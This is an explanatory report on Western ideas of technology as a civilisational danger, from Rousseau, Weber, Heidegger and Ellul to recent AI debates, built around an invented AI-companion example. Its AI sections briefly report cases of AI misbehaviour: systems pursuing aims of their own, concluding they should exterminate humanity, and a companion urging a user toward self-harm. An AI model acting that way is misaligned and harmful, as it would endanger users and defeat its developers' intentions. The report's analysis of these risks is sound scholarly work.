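# Technology and AI as dangers to civilisation in Western thought

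## What does it mean to call technology a danger to civilisation?

Western thinkers have warned for more than a century that technology endangers civilisation. The German sociologist Max Weber, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul each contributed part of the argument, and critics of nuclear weapons, industrial growth and now artificial intelligence (AI) have added to it. The full argument has four parts. First, modern technology gives people more power than they can handle. Second, competition between companies and between states forces people to use that power even when they would rather not. Third, a culture without a shared sense of what life is for cannot restrain either the power or the competition. Fourth, these three conditions reinforce one another, so the danger grows over time.

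Few writers set all of this out in order, and many hold only some of it. The English novelist and essayist Paul Kingsnorth (2025) comes close to the whole in *Against the Machine*, which describes a techno-industrial culture that "has choked Western civilisation", is destroying the Earth and is remaking people in its own image. He traces this process from the first Industrial Revolution to AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds less of it. His 20,000-word essay *The Adolescence of Technology* caused a stir on social media in January 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Amodei argues that AI will give enormous power to a species that may be too immature for it, and that rivalry makes the technology nearly impossible to stop. But he thinks the odds of coming through are good, and he treats the loss of meaning as one worry among many. On 25 May, the Vatican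 published the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo had signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour.

An invented case illustrates each part of the claim. A company has built an AI companion, a program that remembers its user, asks about her day and is always available. The directors suspect that some customers will rely on the companion instead of on friends, and they would like two more years of study. But two rivals are about to launch similar products, so the company releases its companion without the extra study.

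### Power, competition and culture

The power premise is that technical capacity grows faster than the ability to use it well, and that this gap is the danger. Amodei finds it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for what is coming. In the invented case, the company can hold a million intimate conversations at once and adjust each of them to keep the user talking, but nobody, including the user, the directors and the regulator, knows what ten years of that would do to a person who began at thirteen.

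The claim that people cannot handle the power technology gives them may be about human nature or about institutions. The difference matters because no reform would cure a flaw in human nature, but if regulators need five years to understand a product that changes every six months, a country could hire more regulators or slow the product's development. Writers in this tradition often begin with the weaker claim about institutions and end with the stronger one about human nature.

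The evidence on the power premise is mostly historical, and concerns how long societies took to bring earlier technologies under control and how much harm came first. The premise would be weaker if institutions had usually caught up in time, and stronger if the delays had grown longer or if narrow escapes had owed more to luck than to judgement. Because only survivors can consult this record, the absence of a final catastrophe so far is less reassuring than it looks.

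The competition premise concerns multipolar traps, the term game theorists and their popularisers use for situations in which each competitor acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off. *Metacrisis*, an overview of recent writing on global crises, gives climate change as an example. Nobody wants it, but a country that cuts emissions on its own bears the cost and gets little of the benefit. *Metacrisis* also describes an AI company that adopts a culture of wisdom and careful safety work and then loses its market to a faster rival.

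Competition forced the companion company to launch only if its directors would have waited had they been able to trust both rivals to wait. In that case, they were in a trap. If they would have launched anyway because the product was going to make a fortune, their motive was greed. The two are easy to confuse. Amodei describes a race when he writes that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast", but what he later calls the trap is that AI is so valuable a prize that civilisation finds it very hard to put any restraint on it. A rule that binds everyone would free companies from a race they dislike, but it would do much less about a prize they all want, since they would lobby against the rule.

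Analysts can use game theory to work out when a trap exists if they know what each competitor wants, what it can see of the others' conduct, and whether any agreement between them would hold. But a model only shows that a trap is possible, and showing that real companies or states are in one requires evidence of their actual preferences. Cases in which rivals held back matter as much as cases in which they did not. Amodei himself thinks the trap can be eased. He regards stopping AI as untenable, but argues that export controls on chips could slow authoritarian states by a few years and that a common legal framework could moderate the race among companies in democracies.

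The culture premise is the hardest to pin down and the one that most sets this way of thinking apart. It holds that modern societies no longer share an idea of how people ought to live, and so can no longer refuse a technology for making people live badly, which is the reason that matters most. Suppose a legislator wants to stop the companion's launch. If she argues that it leaks private data or harms children, her colleagues will listen. If she argues that it is a counterfeit of friendship and that people ought not to live like that, they will ask whose idea of friendship she wants to impose on everybody else. Kingsnorth describes the loss in religious terms. Position Papers' *The sacrilegious treatment of a sacred world*, a review of his book, reports his view that the West was Christendom, that Christendom died, and that a "culture of inversion" took its place. On this view, looking for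 technical solutions is pointless because the problem is spiritual.

This premise contains two claims. The first is that shared meaning has declined. Surveys can test this, at least roughly, if researchers have asked comparable people the same questions about purpose, trust and belief over several decades. The second is that shared meaning used to restrain technology and competition. Testing this requires comparing societies or periods that encountered the same technology with different degrees of common belief, which surveys of present-day attitudes cannot do. If devout, united societies adopted profitable or military machines as eagerly as divided ones, the decline could still be real, but it would not matter to the argument.

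The meaning may not have to be shared, either. Amodei calls human purpose in a world of powerful AI "a matter of attitude". He thinks people can find it in stories and projects they love, provided society stops tying self-worth to economic value, though he adds that society may handle that change badly. Still, he thinks individuals can supply purpose for themselves, which Kingsnorth's view rules out.

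### How the premises might reinforce one another

The premises describe three separate troubles. They become a single danger to civilisation if each makes the others worse, a further premise that writers often leave unstated. In the invented case, lonely people would buy companions and then spend less time with neighbours, clubs and congregations. This would weaken the common life that might have produced an objection, and it would create more lonely customers. The extra revenue would pay for more capable companions and raise the stakes for the two rivals.

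That story is plausible, but stories of this kind are easy to construct. Research on polycrisis offers a stricter way to assess them. A polycrisis is a set of interacting crises that together do more harm than they would have done separately. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three causal pathways that can connect crises in different global systems: common stresses, domino effects and feedbacks between systems. Only feedbacks amount to mutual reinforcement. If long working hours both keep people away from clubs and lead them to buy AI companions, the two trends share a common stress and neither drives the other. If the companions draw people away from clubs, but the decline of clubs does not affect the use of companions, the link is a domino effect. Evidence that technology, competition and loneliness have all increased since some date does not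 establish any of these pathways.

The reinforcement premise needs causal evidence, which is the hardest kind to provide. It might come from the order of events, or from places where one condition changed for reasons unrelated to the others. Much of the popular literature does not try to offer any. Bridge's *Paul Kingsnorth, “Against the Machine”* agrees with much of Kingsnorth's diagnosis but finds that the book lacks "a sustained argument with clear causal analysis".

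Even a real loop does not necessarily grow without limit. Suppose that each unit of damage to common life leads, after a full turn of the loop, to *g* further units, and that *g* stays constant. The total damage is 1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) if *g* is below 1. If *g* is 0.5, for example, the total approaches twice the original damage. If *g* is 1 or more, the damage grows until something outside the loop stops it. Both are cases of reinforcement, but only the second supports a forecast of ruin. Nobody has measured *g* for anything like the companion case, and forces such as public anger could oppose the loop. Amodei reports that a backlash against AI is already developing, though he thinks much of it is aimed at the wrong targets.

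Amodei also describes how the remedy for one danger can worsen another. He argues that building AI slowly and carefully is in tension with the need of democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, and that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. These examples are a reason to choose remedies with care, but they do not show that the dangers would worsen one another if left alone.

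The idea of a metacrisis joins the premises differently, by claiming that the main global crises share underlying causes. Life Itself's *From Polycrisis to Metacrisis* compares the polycrisis to symptoms and the metacrisis to the illness. There is less agreement about what the illness is. Daniel Schmachtenberger, the idea's best-known proponent, stresses incentives. Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* summarises his argument that win-lose competition multiplied by exponential technology ends by destroying itself. Jonathan Rowson, co-founder of the organisation Perspectiva, looks inward instead. In *Prefixing the World*, he finds the underlying cause in "a deep and pervasive misreading of reality". Purdey (2025), in *The social pathology of polycrisis*, says the roots are both material and ideational. In the terms used above, Schmachtenberger builds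 mainly on power and competition and Rowson mainly on culture.

The choice between a loop and a root affects which remedies seem worth trying. Someone who believes in a loop can hope to weaken it at any point, for instance by taxing companions or reopening the clubs, but a believer in a single root will think both measures only treat symptoms.

The full claim is also demanding, because all four of its premises must be true. If each premise has a 70 per cent chance of being true and the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent. Their independence is doubtful, however, since evidence of weak institutions would support several of them at once. Technology could also be a danger even if the full claim is false, because power and competition could produce a catastrophe in a culture rich in shared meaning.

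### Extinction, collapse and the loss of a worthwhile life

Writers use "civilisational" for at least three outcomes. The first is human extinction. The second is the collapse of institutions, in which people survive but states, markets, courts or supply networks stop working. The third is the loss of a worthwhile way of life, in which institutions may work well but people's lives have become empty or unfree.

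Amodei's essay contains all three. He considers AI systems that come to believe, for strange reasons, that they should exterminate humanity. He worries that democracy rests on the economy's need for the general population, and that the social contract may fail when the economy no longer needs them. He also imagines people whom an AI watches and directs at every moment, and whose lives are "good" in some sense but lack freedom or pride in accomplishment. He calls all this "a serious civilizational challenge", which is fair enough, but evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others. The AI companion will not cause human extinction. It might damage institutions if enough voters took their politics from it. Its critics mostly fear the emptier life, and a survey that found its users lonelier would support that fear without changing the probability of extinction.

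The term *existential risk*, based on a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Of these outcomes, those short of extinction count only if the loss is permanent. A comfortable but unfree world that could never change would therefore count even if nobody had died of it, while a collapse from which people recovered after three centuries would not, however horrific it was.

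Of the three outcomes, the loss of a worthwhile life is the hardest to argue about, because it requires a standard of what is worthwhile. Users of the companion may report that they are content, and a critic can reply that their contentment is part of the damage. This reply is sometimes right. But a critic who would accept no report from users as evidence against the claim has made it untestable, and has to defend it as a moral judgement.

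### Narrow accounts of AI risk

A narrow account traces the danger of AI to a specific cause, such as misaligned goals, misuse or accidents, without relying on a theory of civilisation. Alignment, the central term in such accounts, means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers or users intend. Most of Amodei's essay is narrow. He sorts the risks into AI systems that act on aims of their own, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption and indirect effects, and he discusses defences against each. On a narrow account, the companion is dangerous if it urges a depressed user to harm himself, which its developers never intended, or if a swindler uses it to empty a widow's bank account. Once engineers have fixed both faults, there is no further reason to object on this account. On a civilisational account, technology, economic incentives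 and culture jointly endanger a whole way of life. Someone who holds this view would still object to the companion, and might object even more once it behaved well, since its users would have less reason to leave it. Amodei takes up this kind of concern under indirect effects, where he considers harm that comes about through "normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions".

### Why Western thought

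Non-Western writers have also raised this question. In the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese classic, an old gardener refuses a labour-saving device for drawing water because he believes that people who use machines acquire the heart of a machine. Mohandas Gandhi attacked modern machinery in *Hind Swaraj* in 1909. This report keeps to Western writers for a practical reason. They form a fairly continuous conversation, in which later authors adopt the terms of earlier ones and argue with them, so we can see where an argument changed. The drawback is that a danger that seems new to a European or American author may be familiar elsewhere. Critics of the polycrisis idea point out, for example, that people in the global South have lived with interlocking crises for decades.

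## Where did the idea come from that modern reason drains life of meaning?

The belief that progress has deprived people of their sense of what life is for is older than the steam-powered factory. In 1750 the Academy of Dijon gave its essay prize to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, then an obscure citizen of Geneva, for his *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts*. The academy had asked whether the revival of the sciences and the arts had purified morals. Rousseau replied that souls had grown corrupt as knowledge advanced, as regularly as the tides follow the moon. He thought that learning begins in idleness and breeds more of it, and that it never appears without luxury, which teaches people to enrich themselves by any means. Society then honours talent and forgets integrity, he argued, until it has plenty of physicists and poets but no longer has citizens.

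Most of Rousseau's evidence concerns wars. He argued that Egypt, Greece, Rome and China cultivated learning and were conquered by less learned peoples, while the Scythians and early Persians were formidable without it. This argument measures virtue by success in battle, and it cannot separate the effect of learning from that of wealth, since the defeated states usually had both. Rousseau himself later called the essay "mediocre at best". But his idea that the arts hide people's loss of freedom lasted. He described the arts as spreading garlands of flowers over people's chains, so that those who had lost most would be the last to notice.

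Rousseau's complaint has little to do with machines, but they are central to *Signs of the Times*, which the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle published in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1829. Carlyle called his period the "Mechanical Age" because it practised above all "the great art of adapting means to ends". Later critics called this habit instrumental reason, or reasoning about the most efficient means to an end without asking whether the end is worth having.

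Carlyle was grateful for looms and steamships, which left people better fed and clothed. He also saw that wealth was becoming concentrated and widening the gap between rich and poor, but he left that question to the economists. He was troubled that the habits of the workshop had spread to everything else. Teachers relied on standard systems, missionaries on committees and public dinners, and reformers expected a well-built constitution to make people happy. In the end, he thought, people valued virtue for its profits and believed only in what they could see.

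By 1829 Carlyle had linked machinery, economics and spiritual loss in one essay, but he did not predict ruin. He mocked the alarmists who had been announcing the wreck of the country for fifty years, and he thought human happiness had grown throughout history. He also warned that people who cultivate only the inner life fall into superstition and fanaticism. He conceded that it was almost impossible to tell how far religious unbelief had spread.

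### Two rival explanations

Carlyle thought the problem lay in people's opinions, and that they could cure it by thinking differently. Karl Marx, in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, traced it to ownership. He described four forms of what he called estranged or alienated labour, all of which a hired weaver would experience. The mill owner owns the cloth, so the more the weaver makes, the more he adds to a power that dominates him. The work is forced on him, and he would avoid it "like the plague" if he did not need the wage. Because he works only to stay alive, he also loses the capacity to make things freely and consciously, which Marx considered distinctively human. Finally, he becomes estranged from other people because he sees them, too, in terms of the relation between worker and master.

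Marx then asked who has power over the weaver. He answered that it cannot be the gods or nature, so it must be another man. On this account, the loom does not cause the estrangement, and a change of ownership could end it. Marx wrote the manuscripts in Paris between April and August 1844, but they were not published until 1932, too late for the founders of sociology to use them.

One of those founders, Émile Durkheim, attributed the unhappiness of industrial societies to a lack of rules. In *Suicide* (1897) he used the word anomie for a condition in which society no longer limits what its members may reasonably want. He observed that suicides increased in sudden booms as well as in financial crashes, and that some very poor regions had few, so poverty alone could not explain the pattern. He argued that desires without a limit can never be satisfied, and that this condition had become permanent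 in trade and industry. His figures depended on what local officials were willing to record as suicide, which may have varied with religion and custom, so they are weaker evidence than he supposed.

Marx and Durkheim disagreed about what would help. If the weavers took over the mill and the cloth trade then boomed, Marx would expect their estrangement to fade, while Durkheim would expect new discontent unless they also belonged to an occupational association with the authority to say how much was enough. Neither thought that scientific reasoning itself was the cause.

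### Weber's steel shell

Later critics of technology have repeatedly borrowed Max Weber's account of the connection between religion and economics. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, Weber (1905) started with the Puritans, who regarded restless, systematic work in a worldly calling as the surest sign of true faith. Under the same discipline, they could not spend their earnings on pleasure, so they saved, and their savings became capital.

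Wealth then weakened the faith. Weber quoted John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who feared that religion must produce industry and frugality, and that these must produce riches, which bring pride and love of the world. By Benjamin Franklin's time, people had kept the habits of work but lost their religious basis.

Had the process ended there, it would have limited itself, because each revival would have made its members rich, and their riches would have ended the revival and the discipline it produced. In Weber's last step this limit disappears, because capitalism by his day rested on machine production and no longer required anyone's faith. "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so," he wrote. The force comes from competition. Earlier in the book he explained that the market eliminates a manufacturer who defies its rules for long, and that a worker who will not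 adapt ends up without a job. This account of competition replacing conviction is the closest any of these early writers came to describing a multipolar trap.

Weber admitted that nobody could demonstrate the strength of the Puritan influence with exact statistics, and he said that a full account would also have to examine how economic conditions had shaped Protestantism. But his claim that competition now keeps capitalism going without religion does not depend on his claim that Puritanism helped create it. Even if capitalism had grown out of colonial trade or cheap coal, a mill owner who closed at noon so that his workers could pray would still lose customers to one who stayed open.

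English readers know the result as the "iron cage". As Peter Baehr (2001) explains in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, the phrase comes from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who translated the book in 1930. Weber wrote *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, which Baehr translates as a shell as hard as steel. A prisoner in a cage remains the person he was and may long to get out, whereas a shell is part of the creature that lives in it. Baehr argues that the shell is the more disturbing image because the people Weber had in mind are comfortable and rather pleased with themselves.

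Translators also made Weber sound more like a prophet of doom than he was. In a lecture on politics, he told his German audience that a polar night of icy darkness lay ahead "for the time being". The standard English version left out that qualification, which Baehr points out turned a call for stamina after a lost war into a forecast of civilisational catastrophe. At the end of *The Protestant Ethic*, Weber left open whether new prophets would arise, old ideals would return, or society would harden into "mechanized petrification". He then broke off because he thought a historical study should not pass such judgements.

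### Disenchantment and the limits of science

Twelve years later Weber told an audience of students in Munich that the world had become disenchanted. He meant that people believe they could find out how anything works at any time, because no mysterious forces are at work and everything can in principle be mastered by calculation. He denied that they actually understand everything. In *Science as a Vocation* he says that a streetcar passenger has no idea how the streetcar moves unless he is a physicist, and that people in simpler societies know far more about their own tools. First Things' *Science, Disenchantment, Meaning* describes disenchantment as an attitude of confidence that the world is explainable, not as proof that magical powers are fictitious.

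The link between modern reason and the loss of meaning came from the novelist Leo Tolstoy. He argued that Abraham or a peasant of the past could die having had enough of life, because life had shown him what it had to offer and left him no puzzles he wished to solve. A modern person belongs to a progress that never ends. He grasps only a tiny part of it, and even that is provisional, so his life is still incomplete when he dies. Tolstoy concluded that if death is meaningless, civilised life is too. Weber reported this argument without endorsing it. An obvious objection is that someone may find their life complete in their children or friendships, even though science will advance after they die.

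Weber did agree with Tolstoy that science cannot show people how to live. He argued that every science assumes its results are worth knowing, which no experiment can establish. Doctors know how to prolong life, but medical knowledge does not settle whether a particular life is worth prolonging. Weber also argued that ultimate values conflict. The Sermon on the Mount calls for turning the other cheek, while an ethic of manly dignity calls for resisting evil, and no scientific finding will decide between them. He compared this situation to ancient polytheism and said that each person has to choose a god.

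Science can still help someone choose by establishing what means an end requires, what side effects will follow, and whether the person's convictions are consistent. A psychologist could tell the legislator who wants to stop the AI companion how its users' friendships are likely to change. The psychologist can also clarify the question of whether a society ought to protect friendship even if that makes life less convenient, but cannot answer it.

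This part of Weber's argument seems right, but it does not show that anything has been lost. If science never could supply the purposes of life, something has been lost only if the institutions that did supply them have weakened. Weber believed they had, at least in public life. In a passage that Washington Monthly's *Max Weber's Birthday* (2014) reprinted, he said that the most sublime values had retreated into mysticism or personal relations. The lecture offers little evidence for this historical claim beyond the mood of German students.

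### When mastery turns on people

The philosopher Edmund Husserl thought the trouble was a mistake that philosophers could correct. In *The Crisis of European Sciences* (1936), he argued that scientists since Galileo had described nature in mathematical terms, and that Europeans had come to treat this description as reality itself. They forgot that it depended on the world of ordinary experience, in which things have uses and people have purposes. They then wondered why they found no purposes in science, when scientists had left purposes out of their description. Husserl's former assistant Martin Heidegger later extended the complaint to technology.

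Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno made a much darker argument in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they wrote as German exiles in California and published as a book in 1947. They wanted to know why humanity was sinking into a new barbarism just when it had the means to free itself. They argued that early humans feared a nature that could kill them at any moment and tried to control it, first by magic and myth and later by science. Science controls things by ignoring what makes each one particular, so a laboratory rabbit counts only as a specimen that any other rabbit could replace.

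Horkheimer and Adorno argued that people who set out to control nature end up controlling themselves in the same way. Their example is Odysseus and the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus stops his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He survives only because he has made himself unable to follow what he most wants. The rowers never hear the song, and they must keep rowing. To defeat nature, Odysseus has to suppress the nature in himself and use other men as an engine. Horkheimer and Adorno took the scene as a model of industrial society, in which the owner may enjoy beauty as long as it changes nothing, and the workers have no time for it.

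In the final stage, people regard reason only as a way of finding means, so they can no longer use it to condemn an end. Horkheimer and Adorno credited the Marquis de Sade with seeing this clearly, since his criminals reason well and find no argument against murder. Administrators can then plan for human beings as they would for any other material. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* describes a mild form of this in Hollywood, where researchers sorted audiences by income and studios supplied each group with its films, and the extreme form in the Nazi persecution of the Jews.

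The argument explains how methods might spread from things to people, and some clearly did, as when managers timed workers' movements to speed them up. It is much weaker as history. Its main evidence for the link between mastery of nature and mastery of people is a poem. Slavery is far older than modern science, and if domination was already complete in Homer's time, modern reason cannot have produced it. The argument also does not explain why Germany built extermination camps while Britain and the United States, which were just as industrial and scientific, fought against it.

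Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant, raised a different objection in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). If all reasoning is a disguised form of domination, then so is the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and readers have no grounds to accept it. Horkheimer and Adorno knew of this problem. They wrote in their preface that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thought, but Habermas argued that the rest of the book left them no way to explain how that could be true.

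Habermas answered that people also reason to reach agreement. Two parents who argue about whether their son should leave school may each want to persuade the other with good reasons, without treating the other as material to be used. He called this communicative reason, and thought the real danger was letting markets and bureaucracies settle matters that people ought to settle by talking. The charge of self-contradiction succeeds against the claim that reason is nothing but domination, but not against the claim that calculation has crowded out other kinds of reasoning, which may be true of one hospital or school and false of another.

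### Did the magic and the meaning disappear?

Jason Josephson-Storm, an American scholar of religion, disputes the history behind much of this thinking. *The Myth of Disenchantment* (2017) opens with Marie Curie at a séance in Paris and shows that spiritualism and occultism flourished in the same decades, and often in the same circles, as theories that such beliefs were disappearing. Weber spent time at Ascona, a Swiss resort popular with mystics and neo-pagans. Josephson-Storm also cites surveys in which many Americans still say they believe in ghosts and psychic powers. Even Carlyle's 1829 list of modern contrivances included machines for putting people into "magnetic sleep", a trance then in fashion among healers.

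This evidence refutes the popular story that science drove out magic. It is less of a problem for Weber, who defined disenchantment as a belief about what calculation can achieve in principle. An engineer can consult a medium and still rely entirely on calculation when she designs a bridge. But the evidence is a serious problem for anyone who thinks enchantment used to restrain technology. Belief in spirits was widespread in Victorian Britain and in Curie's Paris, and it did not reduce the number of railways or warships built in either place.

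The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, a practising Catholic, questions whether modern life has lost its meaning. In *A Secular Age* (2007) he rejects what he calls subtraction stories, in which modern people are simply what remained after religion was taken away. He argues that secular societies had to create new moral ideals or adapt old ones, and that they did so. Many of their members find a high purpose in family life, honest work, relieving the suffering of strangers, art, or being true to themselves. Earlier elites would have ranked some of these well below prayer or military glory.

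Taylor describes a sense of flatness in many secular lives, and he thinks people's convictions have become more fragile because their neighbours live decently by quite different ones. His account counts against the claim that modern people have nothing to live for, which surveys can partly test, but it supports the claim that they no longer agree on what to live for. The culture premise depends on that loss of agreement, which can occur even where everybody leads a purposeful life.

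## Why did twentieth-century thinkers say that technology had escaped human control?

Philosophers use the term "autonomous technology" for the thesis that technology develops by its own logic and that people adapt to it more than they direct it. The thinkers who made the idea famous disagreed about what technology is, and therefore about whether anyone could stop it. The German historian Oswald Spengler saw it as the destiny of one culture, and Heidegger saw it as a way of looking at the world. Ellul defined it as the search for the most efficient method in every field. The American historian and critic Lewis Mumford understood it as a way of organising people, and he had more hope than the others that people would stop obeying.

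### One culture's fate

Spengler became famous after the First World War with *The Decline of the West*, which treated cultures as organisms that grow and die. *Man and Technics* (Spengler, 1931) applied this idea to machinery. He thought that Chinese, Indian, Greek and Arab scholars had studied nature out of idle curiosity, while thirteenth-century European monks such as Roger Bacon wanted a working hypothesis that would put nature's forces to use, whether or not it was true. Spengler called the monks' culture Faustian, after the legendary scholar who makes a pact with the devil. In his view, its secret ideal was the perpetual-motion machine, a small world that would run by itself and obey only man.

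By 1931, he believed, this culture could no longer stop itself from seeing nature as something to use. Its members could not look at a waterfall without thinking of electric power, or at grazing cattle without thinking of meat. He also thought that cars had so crowded the great cities that it was quicker to walk, and that felling forests for newsprint had begun to change the climate.

Spengler saw three signs that Western industrial civilisation was ending. The first was that industry needed perhaps a hundred thousand outstanding minds, but the ablest young people were turning to sport, occultism and Indian philosophy. The second was that workers were rebelling against the organisation that fed them. The third was what he called the white nations' "treason to technics", by which he meant teaching engineering to the peoples he called coloured, among whom he counted the Russians. He predicted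 that these peoples would undersell European workers and use machines as a weapon, then throw them away because they had no inner need of them. He thought Europeans could only hold on, like the Roman soldier in Pompeii who died at his post because nobody had relieved him.

Spengler was right that Asian industry would compete with Europe's. But China now makes about half of the world's steel, and Japanese, Korean and Chinese engineers have spent generations improving machines for purposes unrelated to defeating Europe. Even a sympathetic reader can't ignore Spengler's racial argument, because his prediction that the machine would die with the West depends on it. If other peoples can want technology as much as Europeans did, technology is not the fate of a single culture.

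### The river as stock

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger used almost the same example as Spengler's waterfall and drew a different lesson from it. He accepted that technology is a human means to human ends, but thought this definition shallow because it suggests that people only have to handle their tools properly. He asked instead how the world appears to people who live with modern technology.

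Heidegger called the outlook that turns everything into stock *Gestell*, which his English translator rendered as enframing. Things seen this way appear as *Bestand*, or standing-reserve, meaning stock that waits for someone to order it. When engineers build a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, for example, the river becomes part of the plant. It appears as a supplier of water pressure for turbines, which supply current to a network of cables. The old wooden bridge that had joined the banks for hundreds of years left the river as it was. Heidegger thought that a windmill does not belong to *Gestell* either, because its sails depend on the wind's blowing and store no energy.

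Heidegger argued that even people who go to look at the Rhine see it as a tour group does, on a visit that the holiday industry has arranged. He thought people can become stock as well, and pointed to phrases such as "human resources" and the supply of patients for a clinic. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now works for paper mills, which supply newspapers, which supply public opinion.

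Heidegger feared that this outlook would drive out every other. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) gives the example of a forest, which people might come to see only as wood and no longer as sacred. Nobody chose the outlook, so people cannot simply abolish it, and Heidegger wrote that human activity can never directly counter the danger. Yet he also called the outlook "never a fate that compels". He thought that people who notice how things appear to them have already gained some freedom, and he hoped that art might preserve other ways of seeing.

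Heidegger's contrast between old and new technology is less sharp than it sounds. Medieval millers dammed streams and stored the water in ponds to have power when they wanted it, and many lords made their tenants pay to use the mill. More seriously, his account leaves little room for evidence against it. In the 1950s American conservationists fought a plan to dam the river at Echo Park, a canyon in Dinosaur National Monument, and in 1956 Congress dropped it. Plenty of people could evidently still see a river as something other than a source of power. A follower of Heidegger could reply that the canyon survived as a tourist attraction, but if that reply is good, nothing anyone does about a river could count against him. The follower might do better to point to Glen Canyon, where Congress approved a dam in the same year, and which few people knew well enough to defend.

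The philosopher Yuk Hui, in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), objects that Heidegger presented one region's history as everyone's. Heidegger traced modern technology back to Greek ideas about making and truth, and then wrote about what it does to "man". Chinese thinkers had their own understanding of tools, in which skill linked moral life to the order of the cosmos. Hui calls any such link a cosmotechnics. In the *Zhuangzi*, for example, a butcher keeps his knife sharp for nineteen years by cutting only through the gaps between the joints, and a prince who watches him says the butcher has taught him how to live.

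If several such traditions have existed, the Greek story is not humanity's destiny. But the alternatives may not be able to survive contact with modern industry. Nineteenth-century Chinese reformers hoped to adopt Western machines while keeping Chinese thought intact, and Hui himself thinks they failed.

The German poet Friedrich Georg Jünger argued in *The Failure of Technology*, which he wrote in 1939 and published in 1946, that machines use up coal, ore and soil without creating real wealth. He thought they do not save labour either, because every task they remove creates others in mining, repair and administration. He was wrong about labour, at least in the industrial countries, where a typical full-time worker worked about 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and now works fewer than 2,000.

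### Ellul and the most efficient method

Ellul, who taught law and history at Bordeaux, thought machines were only one part of the subject. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) used "technique" to mean all the methods, in any field, that people have reached by reasoning and that are the most efficient of their time. The book discusses economic planning, propaganda, vocational guidance, sport and medicine, and even treats magic as a technique for controlling the gods. It attracted little attention in France, but reached English readers because the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to a research centre in California.

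Ellul thought that technique had always been rational and artificial, but that its modern form had six further features. An imaginary hospital can illustrate five of them. Once the managers know that one way of scheduling operations treats more patients for the same money, they feel they have no choice left to make (automatism). The new schedule requires software, which requires new records and staff to keep them (the linking together of techniques). All these methods follow the same logic, so the managers cannot keep the parts they like and drop the rest (monism). Hospitals in other countries copy the schedule, and so do schools (universalism). If a doctor objects that the schedule is no way to treat the dying, her colleagues regard the objection as a private feeling with no bearing on a technical question (autonomy).

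The remaining feature is self-augmentation, by which Ellul meant that technique grows almost without anyone deciding that it should. Thousands of people each make small improvements, and if one of them fails to find the next step, another soon will. Techniques also combine. The internal combustion engine, for example, made both the car and the aeroplane possible. Among *n* techniques there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 techniques give 45 pairs and 20 give 190. If a fixed share of the pairs is useful, however small, doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the useful combinations. This arithmetic is not Ellul's, but it explains why he expected growth to accelerate. New techniques also cause problems, such as traffic, that people try to solve with more technique.

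Spells never accumulated in this way. Ellul explained that people can blame the magician when a spell fails, whereas anyone can see which of two axes cuts better.

In later work, Jacques Ellul treated technique as a system. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* explains that a change to any element of such a system affects the whole, and a change to the whole affects each element. Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, separate his claim that technology is autonomous from his claim that it determines how people live. Either could be true without the other. A technology might develop without anyone's control and still leave most people's lives unchanged, and a government might deliberately impose one that determined how people lived.

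Self-augmentation describes well how inventions accumulate, but it understates how much people have to do to keep the process going. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and somebody has to decide to pay them. People have also refused technologies that were ready to use. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and in 1978 its voters decided by about one percentage point not to switch it on.

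Ellul himself gave the Greeks as an example of refusal. He believed that in their golden age of science they could have put their discoveries to technical use but chose not to, because they valued self-control and distrusted power. If he was right, a shared idea of how to live once restrained technology, as the culture premise requires. But he also noted that Greek technology developed rapidly in the fifth century BC, when Athens paid for a war fleet with silver from mines worked by slaves and used the fleet to hold an empire. Ellul mentions slavery only as a reason why the Greeks despised manual work, but it also gave their rich men less need of machines.

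The American media critic Neil Postman applied similar ideas to the United States in *Technopoly* (1992), his word for a culture that looks to technology for its purposes as well as its tools. He was interested in small techniques that change what people think they are measuring. He traced numerical marks for students' work to a Cambridge tutor in 1792, and argued that once teachers could give a number to the quality of a thought, they came to regard ability as a quantity.

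### Efficient for whom?

Ellul's automatism works only if efficiency selects a single method. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to argue that it often does not. In the 1870s young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and showed off their nerve, while many women and older riders thought it was dangerous. When air-filled tyres appeared in 1888, their makers promoted them as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and mocked the tyres until riders using them began to win races. The cyclists then saw the tyres as a way to go faster, and by the end of the 1890s the low bicycle with air tyres had become the standard. Until these groups agreed on what a bicycle was for, engineers could not have said which design was the most efficient.

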